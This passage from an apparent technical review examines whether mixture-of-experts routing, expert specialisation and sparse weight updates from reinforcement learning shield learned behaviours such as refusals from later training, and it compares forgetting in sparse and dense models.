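Actual behaviours overlap much more. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues kept six components and switched off all the others completely, this probability rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when they switched off the others only partly, in the most damaging combination. A search that included such combinations kept 150 components. Many of the extra ones seem to suppress other words that the model might have predicted.

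This limits what mask experiments in general can show, because a small set of weights can be sufficient for a behaviour even when the behaviour also depends on other weights. Csordás and colleagues also removed the selected weights, which shows that those weights matter but not that the rest can change freely. Insulation requires the behaviour to survive such changes, because later training alters the remaining weights rather than deleting them.

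For the matching sentence about a prince, 95 of the 150 components appeared again in the same positions. One component that helps carry the princess's gender forward to the next word is important on almost every token, so training on nearly any text could change it. Even predicting this one pronoun therefore depends partly on components that the model uses for most other text.

Some components seem to be specialised. Bushnaq and colleagues found several that were active almost only at the start of emoticons, and they edited the output of one so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same aim with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked because the model had an unusually clear set of components for emoticons.

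The decomposition is also imperfect. When components it marked as unnecessary were removed at random, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training, and a long enough search found combinations whose removal made its output useless. Still, the result means that weak clusters in the weight graph don't rule out separate mechanisms, because the mechanisms may be directions that run through many units. But neither Gao and colleagues nor Bushnaq and colleagues trained their models further on new data, so they did not test whether such mechanisms stay intact when the rest of the network changes.

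## Whether experts specialise in whole behaviours

An expert in an MoE model can protect a learned behaviour only if it helps produce that behaviour, and it protects the behaviour well only if it does little else. For example, an expert that helps produce refusals but also processes recipes receives gradients whenever the model trains on recipes.

Showing that an expert takes part in something is much easier than showing that it does nothing else. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make this point in *RouterInterp* about earlier reports of experts for particular languages and tasks. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may have many other roles that make up most of what it does. Most research on this question has studied subjects and types of word in ordinary text, so it is only indirect evidence about drives.

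### Features that predict routing

Text contains far more topics, grammatical constructions and patterns of reasoning than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues contrast two hypotheses about how experts divide this work. Under domain specialisation, each expert handles related things, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under superposed specialisation, which they favour, each expert handles a mix of unrelated things.

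Their method relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

TopK keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and c to bring x̂ as close as possible to x. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers work out its meaning by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature ideally responds to just one thing, unlike single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. Lasy and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 features for OLMoE, with 32 active for each token. They used dictionaries of 131,072 features for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer.

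For each expert, Lasy and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would affect whether the router selects that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects. No feature could count for more than one expert. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. The researchers then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

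An expert with a single domain should have all its features in one cluster. If features fell into 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but closer to chance than to a single domain. In the automated descriptions, one expert responds to both C and C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs. Another responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

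Both reference points are rough. An expert devoted to programming could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a count of one is a very strict standard for coherence. The chance figure assumes clusters of equal size and would be lower if some were much larger than others.

Lasy and colleagues also tested whether a list of separate features explains routing better than a single theme. They had a language model read a description of an expert and predict which passages would activate it, then scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Descriptions built from features scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for tables of each expert's most frequent tokens. Always predicting that the expert would be active scores 0.26. Even the best descriptions fall well short of 1 and leave much of the routing unexplained.

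*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives the main rival account, and concludes that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks. Its descriptions scored above 0.8 for most experts in its own test, but only 0.38 and 0.31 in the test by Lasy and colleagues. That paper's own test was easier. Half of the passages activated the expert, so always predicting activity would have scored 0.67. Those passages were also among the ones that activated the expert most strongly.

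### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues' first explanation is that two features interfere with each other if they share the same weights and are often active together. Preprocessor directives and herbs rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert can transform each differently with little interference. A router that sends dissimilar material to the same expert therefore makes fuller use of that expert.

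This arrangement reduces interference while the model is running, but might increase it during training. If a recipe and a malware request overlap inside the expert, a gradient step on the recipe also changes the response to the malware request, even if the two never appear together.

The second explanation is load balancing. A single document is mostly about one subject, so a small batch contains few subjects. If the balancing loss requires each small batch to use all the experts about equally, each subject, such as recipes or computer code, has to be spread across all of them. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, which presumably cover many subjects, but its balancing loss was calculated over much smaller micro-batches.

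Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, describe how balancing could have this effect. In a simplified model, they write each token's vector as a part μ that all the tokens share plus a part ξ of its own. A router with weight matrix P then computes

scores = Pμ + Pξ

The part of the representation that all tokens in a batch share pushes them toward the same experts, which unbalances the load. A router that nearly minimises a simplified balancing loss provably gives this part's contribution to the scores, Pμ, almost the same value for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the softmax nor the top k, so the shared part then has almost no effect on routing. In a micro-batch of recipes, the tokens largely share a subject, so balancing trains the router not to use the subject when choosing experts.

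Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this may explain an earlier finding that models lose their specialisation by topic when balancing works on small batches. They observed that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the shared direction, while the routers of two models trained without the loss do not.

### What each expert adds to the output

The router's choice does not show how much an expert contributes once it runs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured the contributions in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the output of each layer. That output is a weighted sum over the selected experts, so the activity of a feature with encoder direction w splits exactly into one term per expert:

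activity = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + constant

Here gⱼ is expert j's routing share and uⱼ is its output. If two experts have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs score 1 and 4 along w, they contribute 0.6 and 1.6. The second expert supplies 73% of the activity despite its smaller share.

Contributions to features were much more concentrated than routing shares. In layer 30, the selected expert with the largest routing share received 23% of the total on average, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its activity. Zhuo and colleagues called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least a fifth of the feature's activity on average. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and most pairs of experts were dominant for almost none of the same features.

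The features also had recognisable themes. In layer 30, one expert's features mostly concerned Java and Android, another's the code for web pages, and a third's geography and weather. This gives more support to the idea that experts can protect behaviours. If one or two experts supply a feature, training that does not change them leaves the feature's main source in that layer intact.

The two sets of results are partly compatible. Lasy and colleagues looked for input features that lead to an expert's selection, while Zhuo and colleagues looked at features of the expert's output. An expert might receive varied tokens but contribute strongly to only some of them. In layer 30, each expert is dominant for about 9,000 features on average, so an expert with a clear theme could still be dominant for many unrelated ones. The models also differ. Qwen3 was trained with load balancing over large batches,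 which should allow more specialisation by subject than OLMoE's micro-batches.

But Zhuo and colleagues counted only positive contributions. If an expert prevents unsafe answers by suppressing other features, their method would not count that suppression, so it could miss an important part of a drive.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the reports of specialised experts with those of mixed ones. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including its expert's routing share:

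importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) × ‖w‖

Here p is the routing share, a is the neuron's activity, w is the neuron's vector of output weights, and the sum runs over all tokens from one group of text. The paper did this for nine groups of text in six models and selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group.

Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups. Only 28–40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, but 66–83% of these exclusive neurons were in just 13–23% of the experts. Experts still generally served several groups, so specialisation by subject is clearer in neurons than in whole experts.

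### A few experts used on every subject

The case against specialisation is strongest if a model uses the same experts for everything. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe such a "standing committee" of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they listed the k experts with the highest average routing weight, where k is the number of experts that run for each token. They then measured the overlap between each pair of domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

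The average overlap between the lists of experts for different domains was 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so the lists were nearly the same.

A committee consists of experts that reach the top k in more than 80% of domains and have the best combinations of high and steady rank. In the layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe in detail, committees had two to five members and took 30–71% of the routing weight. The members often processed words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many other experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has committees even though it has two shared experts.

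These experts seem to matter to the model's answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router from using the committee in one layer at a time, testing three representative layers. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. However, they did not remove an equal number of other experts for comparison, so disrupting the routing at all may have caused part of the damage.

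The overlap figures probably overstate how much the experts are shared. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token is often part of standard wording used for every subject. Load balancing would also make it hard for a few experts to take most of the weight on all tokens. Still, if a drive depends on an expert that handles common words and the format of questions, almost any later training will reach it.

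### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing has no separate logic of its own to discover. The router is a linear map, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their vectors h₁ and h₂:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

They prove a tighter bound that accounts for the directions in which the vectors vary most. Under both bounds, tokens with similar vectors must have similar scores and so tend to use similar experts. Tokens with dissimilar vectors can also use similar experts, because the router ignores some differences between vectors. Specialisation therefore comes from how the model arranges its internal vectors, which the router carries over into its choice of experts. In the five models they tested, texts with similar vectors consistently used similar experts, and texts with dissimilar vectors sometimes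 did too.

This also explains how experts can appear to specialise by subject, since texts on different subjects tend to have different vectors. But other properties of a text also affect its vectors. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems written by 60 different language models and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they identified the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. These sets of experts overlapped by about 60% when different language models solved the same problem, which was no more than when the same language model solved different problems. The overlap was much higher when both the problem and the language model were the same. The way a solution was written affected routing about as much as the problem did. All the texts were mathematical, though, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence against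 broad divisions between subjects such as mathematics and cookery.

Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts as the model read them. Expert use diverged as the model generated an answer to the question. When the researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated text. They did not find the same pattern in an instruction-tuned model that doesn't produce long reasoning.

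A drive appears in what a model writes or does, so researchers who record routing only for prompts could miss experts that matter to that drive. The geometric account also fits the earlier evidence that routes can change while the router is frozen.

### Training experts to work in groups

If ordinary training gives experts mixed roles, a different training objective might give them clearer ones. The tokens in a document usually belong to the same domain, so *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricts them to one shared pool of experts during training. Different documents can have different pools, and nobody has to label the documents by domain.

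For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all T tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = top d of (1/T) Σ pₜ

The method sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the others to sum to one, and then selects the top k for each token as usual. Suppose four experts have average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool holds the first two. A token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to the third expert. Because that expert is outside the pool, the token goes to the second, whose probability becomes 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

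The pool size varies at random between documents, from the number of experts each token uses to the full set. A model trained with a fixed pool size performed well only with groups of roughly that size. Load balancing over a few documents at a time made training unstable, because it pushed each document's tokens toward many experts while the pool restricted them to a few. Balancing over a much larger set of documents removed most of this conflict, since different documents can use different experts.

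The researchers trained EMO on a trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. It has 14 billion parameters, of which about a billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The baseline differed only in its training objective. With all experts available, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the baseline 42.4%. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the baseline on the other four sets of tests.

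In the main test, the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to one domain, such as physics or history, and removed the others. They ranked experts by average routing probability on a small set of examples. The table gives the approximate loss of accuracy, averaged over the domains in MMLU and a harder version of it.

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (32 of 128) | 1 point | 10 points |
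| 12.5% (16 of 128) | 3 points | 15 points |

The baseline's losses are large relative to its advantage over guessing. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that falls from 42% to 32% loses more than half of that advantage. A more sophisticated method of choosing experts did not prevent these losses when the groups were small. Knowledge of a subject in a standard MoE is therefore spread well beyond the quarter of experts used most for that subject.

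The averages exclude a miscellaneous category called "other". In an earlier pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's small groups did worse in this category than small models trained from scratch. One would expect this if the groups specialise, because a mixed set of questions needs several of them.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped tokens by which experts processed them. The baseline's groups had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, US politics, and reviews of films and music. The division by subject was clearest in the later layers, and early layers showed little of it in either model.

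Developers may not need to use this objective from the start. In one experiment, the standard model trained on a trillion tokens before the document pools were applied for the final 50 billion. Its MMLU score was 42.3% with all its experts and 38.8% with 32. EMO's score fell less, from 42.8% to 41.4%, but the late change still produced a good deal of separation.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also fine-tuned a group of 32 experts on its own, then put it back into the full model in place of the original versions. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts had done alone, possibly because tokens could again go to experts that had not had the extra training. They describe this as a preliminary test. It shows that new learning in a group of experts can work with the rest of the model, but it does not measure insulation, because they do not report whether performance on other subjects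 changed.

### Subject matter and behaviour

EMO separates documents into pools, so it would separate behaviours only if each behaviour appeared in one kind of document. Refusals of malware requests might end up in the same pool as other text about computer security. A tendency to flatter the user could arise in conversations on any subject, so the model would have to store it in many pools or in the shared components. Grouping by document therefore seems more likely to isolate knowledge of a subject than a general tendency.

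Research on refusal suggests that ordinary MoE models also route more by subject than by behaviour. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that routing depends more on what a request is about than on whether the model refuses it. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that how often an expert is selected is a poor guide to where the model computes refusal.

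The idea of a single "refusal expert" is therefore a simplification. A refused request for malware is probably routed to many of the same experts as harmless programming questions. Later training on code would then change those experts even if the training data contained no refusals. The finding about selection frequency is also a reason to be cautious about experiments that identify safety experts by how often they run, including Liang and colleagues' work on bypassed experts.

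Behaviour may still influence which neurons matter most within the experts. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with tasks on similar material that required written answers. The top neurons for the two formats overlapped by only 35%, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format, so the form of a task can affect which neurons matter most even when the subject is the same. The researchers did not test refusal or any other drive in this way.

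### Unrelated training in a drive's expert

The more kinds of text an expert responds to, the harder it is for later training to avoid that expert. Suppose text falls into 50 equally common kinds and later training covers ten of them, chosen at random. An expert that responds to only one kind has an 80% chance of being left out, while one that responds to 11 kinds has a chance of about 6%. This crude calculation probably overestimates the chance for real experts, because Lasy and colleagues counted clusters for only the 20 most predictive features, and an expert may respond to many other features.

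The subject of a dataset is a poor guide to which learned behaviours will survive fine-tuning on it. An expert involved in refusing malware requests may also handle herbs and spices, so fine-tuning on recipes could affect those refusals. If features share experts because they rarely occur together, a behaviour could well share its experts with unrelated subjects. To predict the effect of fine-tuning, developers would need to record which experts the model uses for the behaviour and for the new data, both when it reads text and when it writes it.

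The drive may change little even if later training uses the same expert. Zhou and colleagues found little overlap between the top neurons for different kinds of text, which suggests that recipes and refusals could rely on largely different neurons in the same expert. They also found that neurons kept almost the same order of importance from one checkpoint to the next during post-training, with median rank correlations of 0.997 to 0.998, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 in pretraining. Post-training therefore seems to leave neurons' roles mostly unchanged, although small changes that matter to a particular behaviour could occur even when the ranking is stable. When both kinds of input reach the same expert, any protection has to come from separation between the neurons or directions inside it, as in a dense model.

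## How many parameters a training run changes

Even when later training reaches the experts behind a learned behaviour, it may leave most of their weights unchanged. Since 2025, several groups have compared language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that most of the stored weights were identical. If all the weights behind a behaviour were among these, they would be unchanged in any architecture. But the studies did not track behaviours, and most of the models were being trained on mathematics and code.

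### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The models covered seven algorithms, counting DPO as one. Training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of their weights unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86% after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

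The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in every layer. The exception was the normalisation weights, which hardly ever changed. The unchanged weights sit in the same matrices as changed ones and take part in the same computations, so they don't form a separate module. The updates also had nearly full rank, meaning they acted in almost as many independent directions as a matrix of that size allows. A sparse update can still have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries but affects all 1,000 directions. Some of the measured rank may come from the way computers store the weights, because rounding each weight separately can also raise the rank.

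Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well on average, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched those from full training. This suggests that the frozen weights had contributed little to what the models learned.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the sparsity. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one model and 69% in another, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more exceptions to the pattern that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. One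 supervised run left 60% of the weights unchanged, and one reinforcement learning run left only 47% unchanged.

### Counting a weight as unchanged

These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance is too loose for small weights. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. With a much stricter tolerance, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for another.

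Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test equivalent to checking whether each weight's stored value is identical before and after training. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than fine-tuning does, but often far fewer than measurements with the older tolerance found. For example, 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview were unchanged by this test, compared with 77.4% according to Wu and colleagues, who used the older tolerance.

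### Changes that rounding hides

Even an exact comparison of weights stored in bf16 misses most of the changes training makes. Bf16 keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in rounding. Standard training software therefore keeps a master copy of every weight in a more precise 32-bit format. The optimiser updates this copy, and the model runs on a version rounded to bf16.

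For example, a weight whose master copy is exactly 0.02 runs as 0.020020 in bf16, because the nearest values that bf16 can represent are 0.019897, 0.020020 and 0.020142. If each training step raises the master copy by 0.000003, the master copy reaches 0.020078 after 26 steps, and the model still uses 0.020020. The 27th step takes the master copy past the midpoint between 0.020020 and 0.020142, so the model's weight jumps to 0.020142. If training had stopped after 26 steps, the published weight would have been identical to the original, even though every step had raised the master copy.

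Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five dense models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% looked the same after rounding because the learning rate was only 0.000003. Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less, whatever the size of the gradient. In the models they examined, 95% to 98% of weights were too large for one such step to show after rounding, unless the master copy was already close to the midpoint between two rounded values. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the role of step size: when they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

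These results contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that one training run left 72% of the weights untouched. But the sparsity still matters for behaviour, because the model computes with rounded weights. A change to a master weight has no effect on the outputs until the weight crosses the midpoint between two rounded values. A behaviour can therefore stay exactly the same for many steps while the master weights behind it drift, and then begin to change without any change in the training data.

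The hidden changes carry over to the next training stage if it starts from the master copy, but they are lost if it starts from published bf16 weights. When they carry over, many weights may already be close to switching to a different bf16 value.

Some training set-ups have no master copy, so small updates cannot accumulate. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, cites a case in which 77% to 98% of the weights of small language models never changed during full fine-tuning in bf16. This protects old weights only by discarding much of what the model should have learned. In another case the paper cites, a robot model scored 10 after training entirely in bf16 and 90 after more precise training.

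### Why separate runs change the same weights

Different training runs change many of the same weights. If each run changed a random set instead, a long series of runs would eventually reach nearly every weight. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds, and each run changed about 37% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, about 61% also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. The overlap remained well above chance when the runs also used different data and algorithms.

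Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same small model. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

Their explanation begins with the fact that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly. Under their assumptions, this limits the size of the weight update ΔW. A trained weight matrix amplifies some directions far more than others, and a small update cannot turn the strongest directions very far. If θ is the largest angle by which the leading directions turn, then

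sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / gap

where the gap is the difference in strength between the weakest of the leading directions and the next one down. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that updates therefore go mostly into weaker directions, to which the outputs are less sensitive, and that rounding then hides the smallest changes. The inequality limits only how far the strong directions can turn. The claim that updates avoid them rests on experiments.

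In one experiment, researchers rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions alone and called the weights with the largest values in this version "principal". Reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the small weights, than chance would predict. In another experiment, they trained only the principal half of the weights. The average mathematics score after 320 steps was 53.8, compared with 55.4 when they trained the other half and 57.4 when they trained all the weights. They also rotated or rearranged the weights of certain layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap between the weights changed in different runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the overlap depends on how the original model's weights are arranged.

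Rounding could be a simpler explanation for much of the overlap. It hides changes to large weights more often than changes to small ones, and all runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Principal weights tend to be large, so their changes are harder to see, and rotating a layer alters the sizes of its individual weights. The experiment that trained each half separately avoids this problem because it doesn't count visible changes, but the two halves differed by only 1.6 points.

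Two runs that change the same weights can also have different effects. Wu and colleagues compared updates from separate reinforcement-learning runs and found them nearly perpendicular in every layer. Two updates can be perpendicular even when they change exactly the same weights. Knowing which weights a run is likely to change is therefore little help in predicting whether it will strengthen or weaken a behaviour that uses them.

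### Coverage in a mixture-of-experts model

A training step can change almost all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, even though each token uses only a few experts. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B under five reinforcement-learning set-ups. An average step changed more than 99.4% of the weights in the 32-bit master copy, but only 0.60% to 0.70% of the bf16 weights.

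| Number format | Weights changed by an average step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| fp16 (16-bit, with finer spacing than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

Based on the figure for the master copy, at most about 35 of the model's 6,144 experts could have kept all their weights unchanged. Experts hold about 95% of the model's weights, judging by its total and active parameter counts, and the limit of 35 assumes that every unchanged master weight belongs to an expert. The other experts did not necessarily all process tokens, because weight decay and leftover momentum can also change a weight.

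Hu and colleagues also looked at whole tensors, the arrays in which software stores weights. About 5% to 6% of tensors had no visible change in a given step, but most of these were not expert tensors. Of the expert tensors they tracked over ten consecutive steps, 98% changed visibly at every step, so at most about 2% can have had no visible change at any one step. Only 14, or 0.46%, never changed visibly.

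Most of the unchanged tensors probably hold normalisation weights, which Wu and colleagues also found almost never change. These weights are often close to 1, where a weight has to move by 0.002 to 0.004 before its bf16 value changes. At 0.000003 per step, that takes hundreds of steps in the same direction. Their apparent stability may therefore be due more to rounding than to any protection from training.

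The expert result is limited in two ways. A tensor counts as changed if even one of its weights changes, so an expert that changed at every step may have changed very little. The percentages also imply about 3,072 expert tensors, half the number of experts. Either Hu and colleagues tracked only some of the experts, or each tensor combined several, which could hide an idle expert.

Routing doesn't seem to be the main reason so few weights visibly change. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for dense models, with 1.1% of weights changing per step in Qwen3-4B and 1.9% in Qwen2.5-72B. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, 1% to 2% of the weights in a 106-billion-parameter MoE model changed per step, more than in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The magnitude of the weights and the learning rate probably matter more than whether the model has experts.

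### Longer training runs

The share of weights that change in one step is a poor guide to how many change over a whole run. Hu and colleagues found that the share visibly changed per step fell from about 0.75% in the early steps to below 0.56% by the eighth. But the number of weights that differ from the original model keeps growing. Wu and colleagues saw update sparsity fall as reinforcement learning continued in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. In data from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, a run of more than 3,000 steps on varied tasks left 38% of a small model's weights unchanged. Three other runs from the same starting model, on mathematics or code alone, left 46% to 54% unchanged.

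The share of parameters that training has changed can level off. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the unchanged share settled at around 80%. A full run on Qwen3-30B-A3B left 91.7% of parameters unchanged, the highest figure that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report. If every step had changed a new 0.6% of the parameters, the run would have changed the other 8.3% in about 14 steps.

It takes longer because many of the same weights change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that about half of the weights that changed at the start of their tracking had also changed earlier, and that this share rose to about three-quarters by the tenth step. Some of these weights may be alternating between two neighbouring bf16 values. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 8% of weights in one run changed during training but returned to their starting values, so a comparison of the first and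 last versions missed them.

### Whether the spared weights include a behaviour's own

Leaving most weights unchanged protects a behaviour only if those include the weights it needs. Suppose a training run leaves 91.7% of weights unchanged, and the ones it changes are chosen at random. The chance that ten given weights all stay the same is then 42%, and for a hundred weights it is about 0.02%. A drive in a language model surely depends on far more than a hundred weights, so sparse updates could leave them all unchanged only if training systematically avoided them.

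If a model learned a drive through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training may tend to change the same weights that learning the drive changed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that started from the same model but used different seeds, data and algorithms. One run changed 59% of the weights that the other had changed, compared with 23% expected by chance. These runs were separate, so applying the result to successive stages of training is an extrapolation.

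Abilities from pretraining may be better protected during reinforcement learning, which seems to change principal weights the least. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights sharply damaged reasoning. It is unknown whether refusals or other drives rely on them.

None of these studies identified the weights behind a drive and then checked whether unrelated training had changed them. The closest measurement is from the earlier work on GPT-2, where the weight vectors linked to toxic text barely changed when DPO suppressed that text. But that training targeted the behaviour, and the model was small and dense.

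A direct test would need to compare a drive's weights with other weights of the same size, because small weights change visibly more often regardless of their function. It would also need to track the 32-bit master copy of the weights and test the drive itself before and after training.

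## Whether sparse models forget less

Since 2025, several groups have measured forgetting directly in sparse models by training them on new material and then retesting what the models could do before. Most of the tests cover text prediction, knowledge and skills, but one group tested refusal.

### A dense and a sparse model of similar ability

A fair comparison needs a dense model and an MoE model that start out about equally good and learn the new material about equally well. Chu and colleagues made such a comparison while testing their column-based design. They chose an ordinary MoE model with 2.4 billion parameters, about 500 million of them active per token, and a dense model with 1.1 billion, because the two had similar losses after pretraining. In separate runs, they trained each model on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German, without any of the old data. The table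 shows how much each model's loss rose on the original kind of web text.

| New material | MoE model | Dense model | Extra forgetting in the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.229 | 0.252 | 10% |
| Mathematics | 0.110 | 0.134 | 22% |
| Code | 0.296 | 0.385 | 30% |
| German | 0.410 | 0.494 | 20% |
| Average | 0.261 | 0.316 | 21% |

The average loss on the new material fell by 0.734 in the MoE model and 0.735 in the dense one, so the MoE model's lower forgetting can't be explained by it learning less. But it still forgot a lot. Its perplexity on web text (the exponential of the loss, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between) rose by about 30%, compared with 37% for the dense model. Training on some of the old data reduced forgetting much more than the MoE architecture did. When about a quarter of the training text came from the original corpus, the dense model's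 loss on web text rose by only 0.087, a third of the rise in the MoE model without old data.

The MoE model's advantage may have causes other than sheltered experts. It had more than twice as many total parameters as the dense model, and Chu and colleagues froze its router and balancing biases while training all of the dense model. They ran each experiment only once, but the MoE model forgot less in all four subjects, whether or not the training included old data. Thérien and colleagues had also found that MoE models were surprisingly robust when training moved to German or code.

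Even with the router frozen, 21.7% of the tokens in the new material went to a different set of experts after training, compared with 30.7% when the router trained too. Routes for the old text may have changed less, and most of them must still have worked, because forgetting raised the loss by only 0.26. In a separate test, Chu and colleagues gave each token the experts chosen for another token, and the loss rose by about 4.5.

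Average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of whether a drive survives. If a drive affects one token in ten thousand, and the loss on each of those tokens rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. The drive could disappear without visibly changing the figures in the table.

### Load balancing and old knowledge

If idle experts protect old knowledge, load balancing should make forgetting worse by putting those experts to use. Hou and Yurtsever (2026) provide evidence on this in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*. They continued OLMoE's pretraining on code for 16,500 steps under four approaches: no balancing, the usual balancing loss, biases that move by a fixed step, and biases that move in proportion to the imbalance.

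| Balancing during code training | Experts with less than a quarter of an equal load | Perplexity on earlier text | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before code training) | – | 5.46 | 55% |
| None | 29% | 7.23 | 50% |
| Balancing loss | 2% | 7.21 | 49% |
| Fixed-step biases | 0% | 7.36 | 46% |
| Proportional biases | 0% | 7.39 | 46% |

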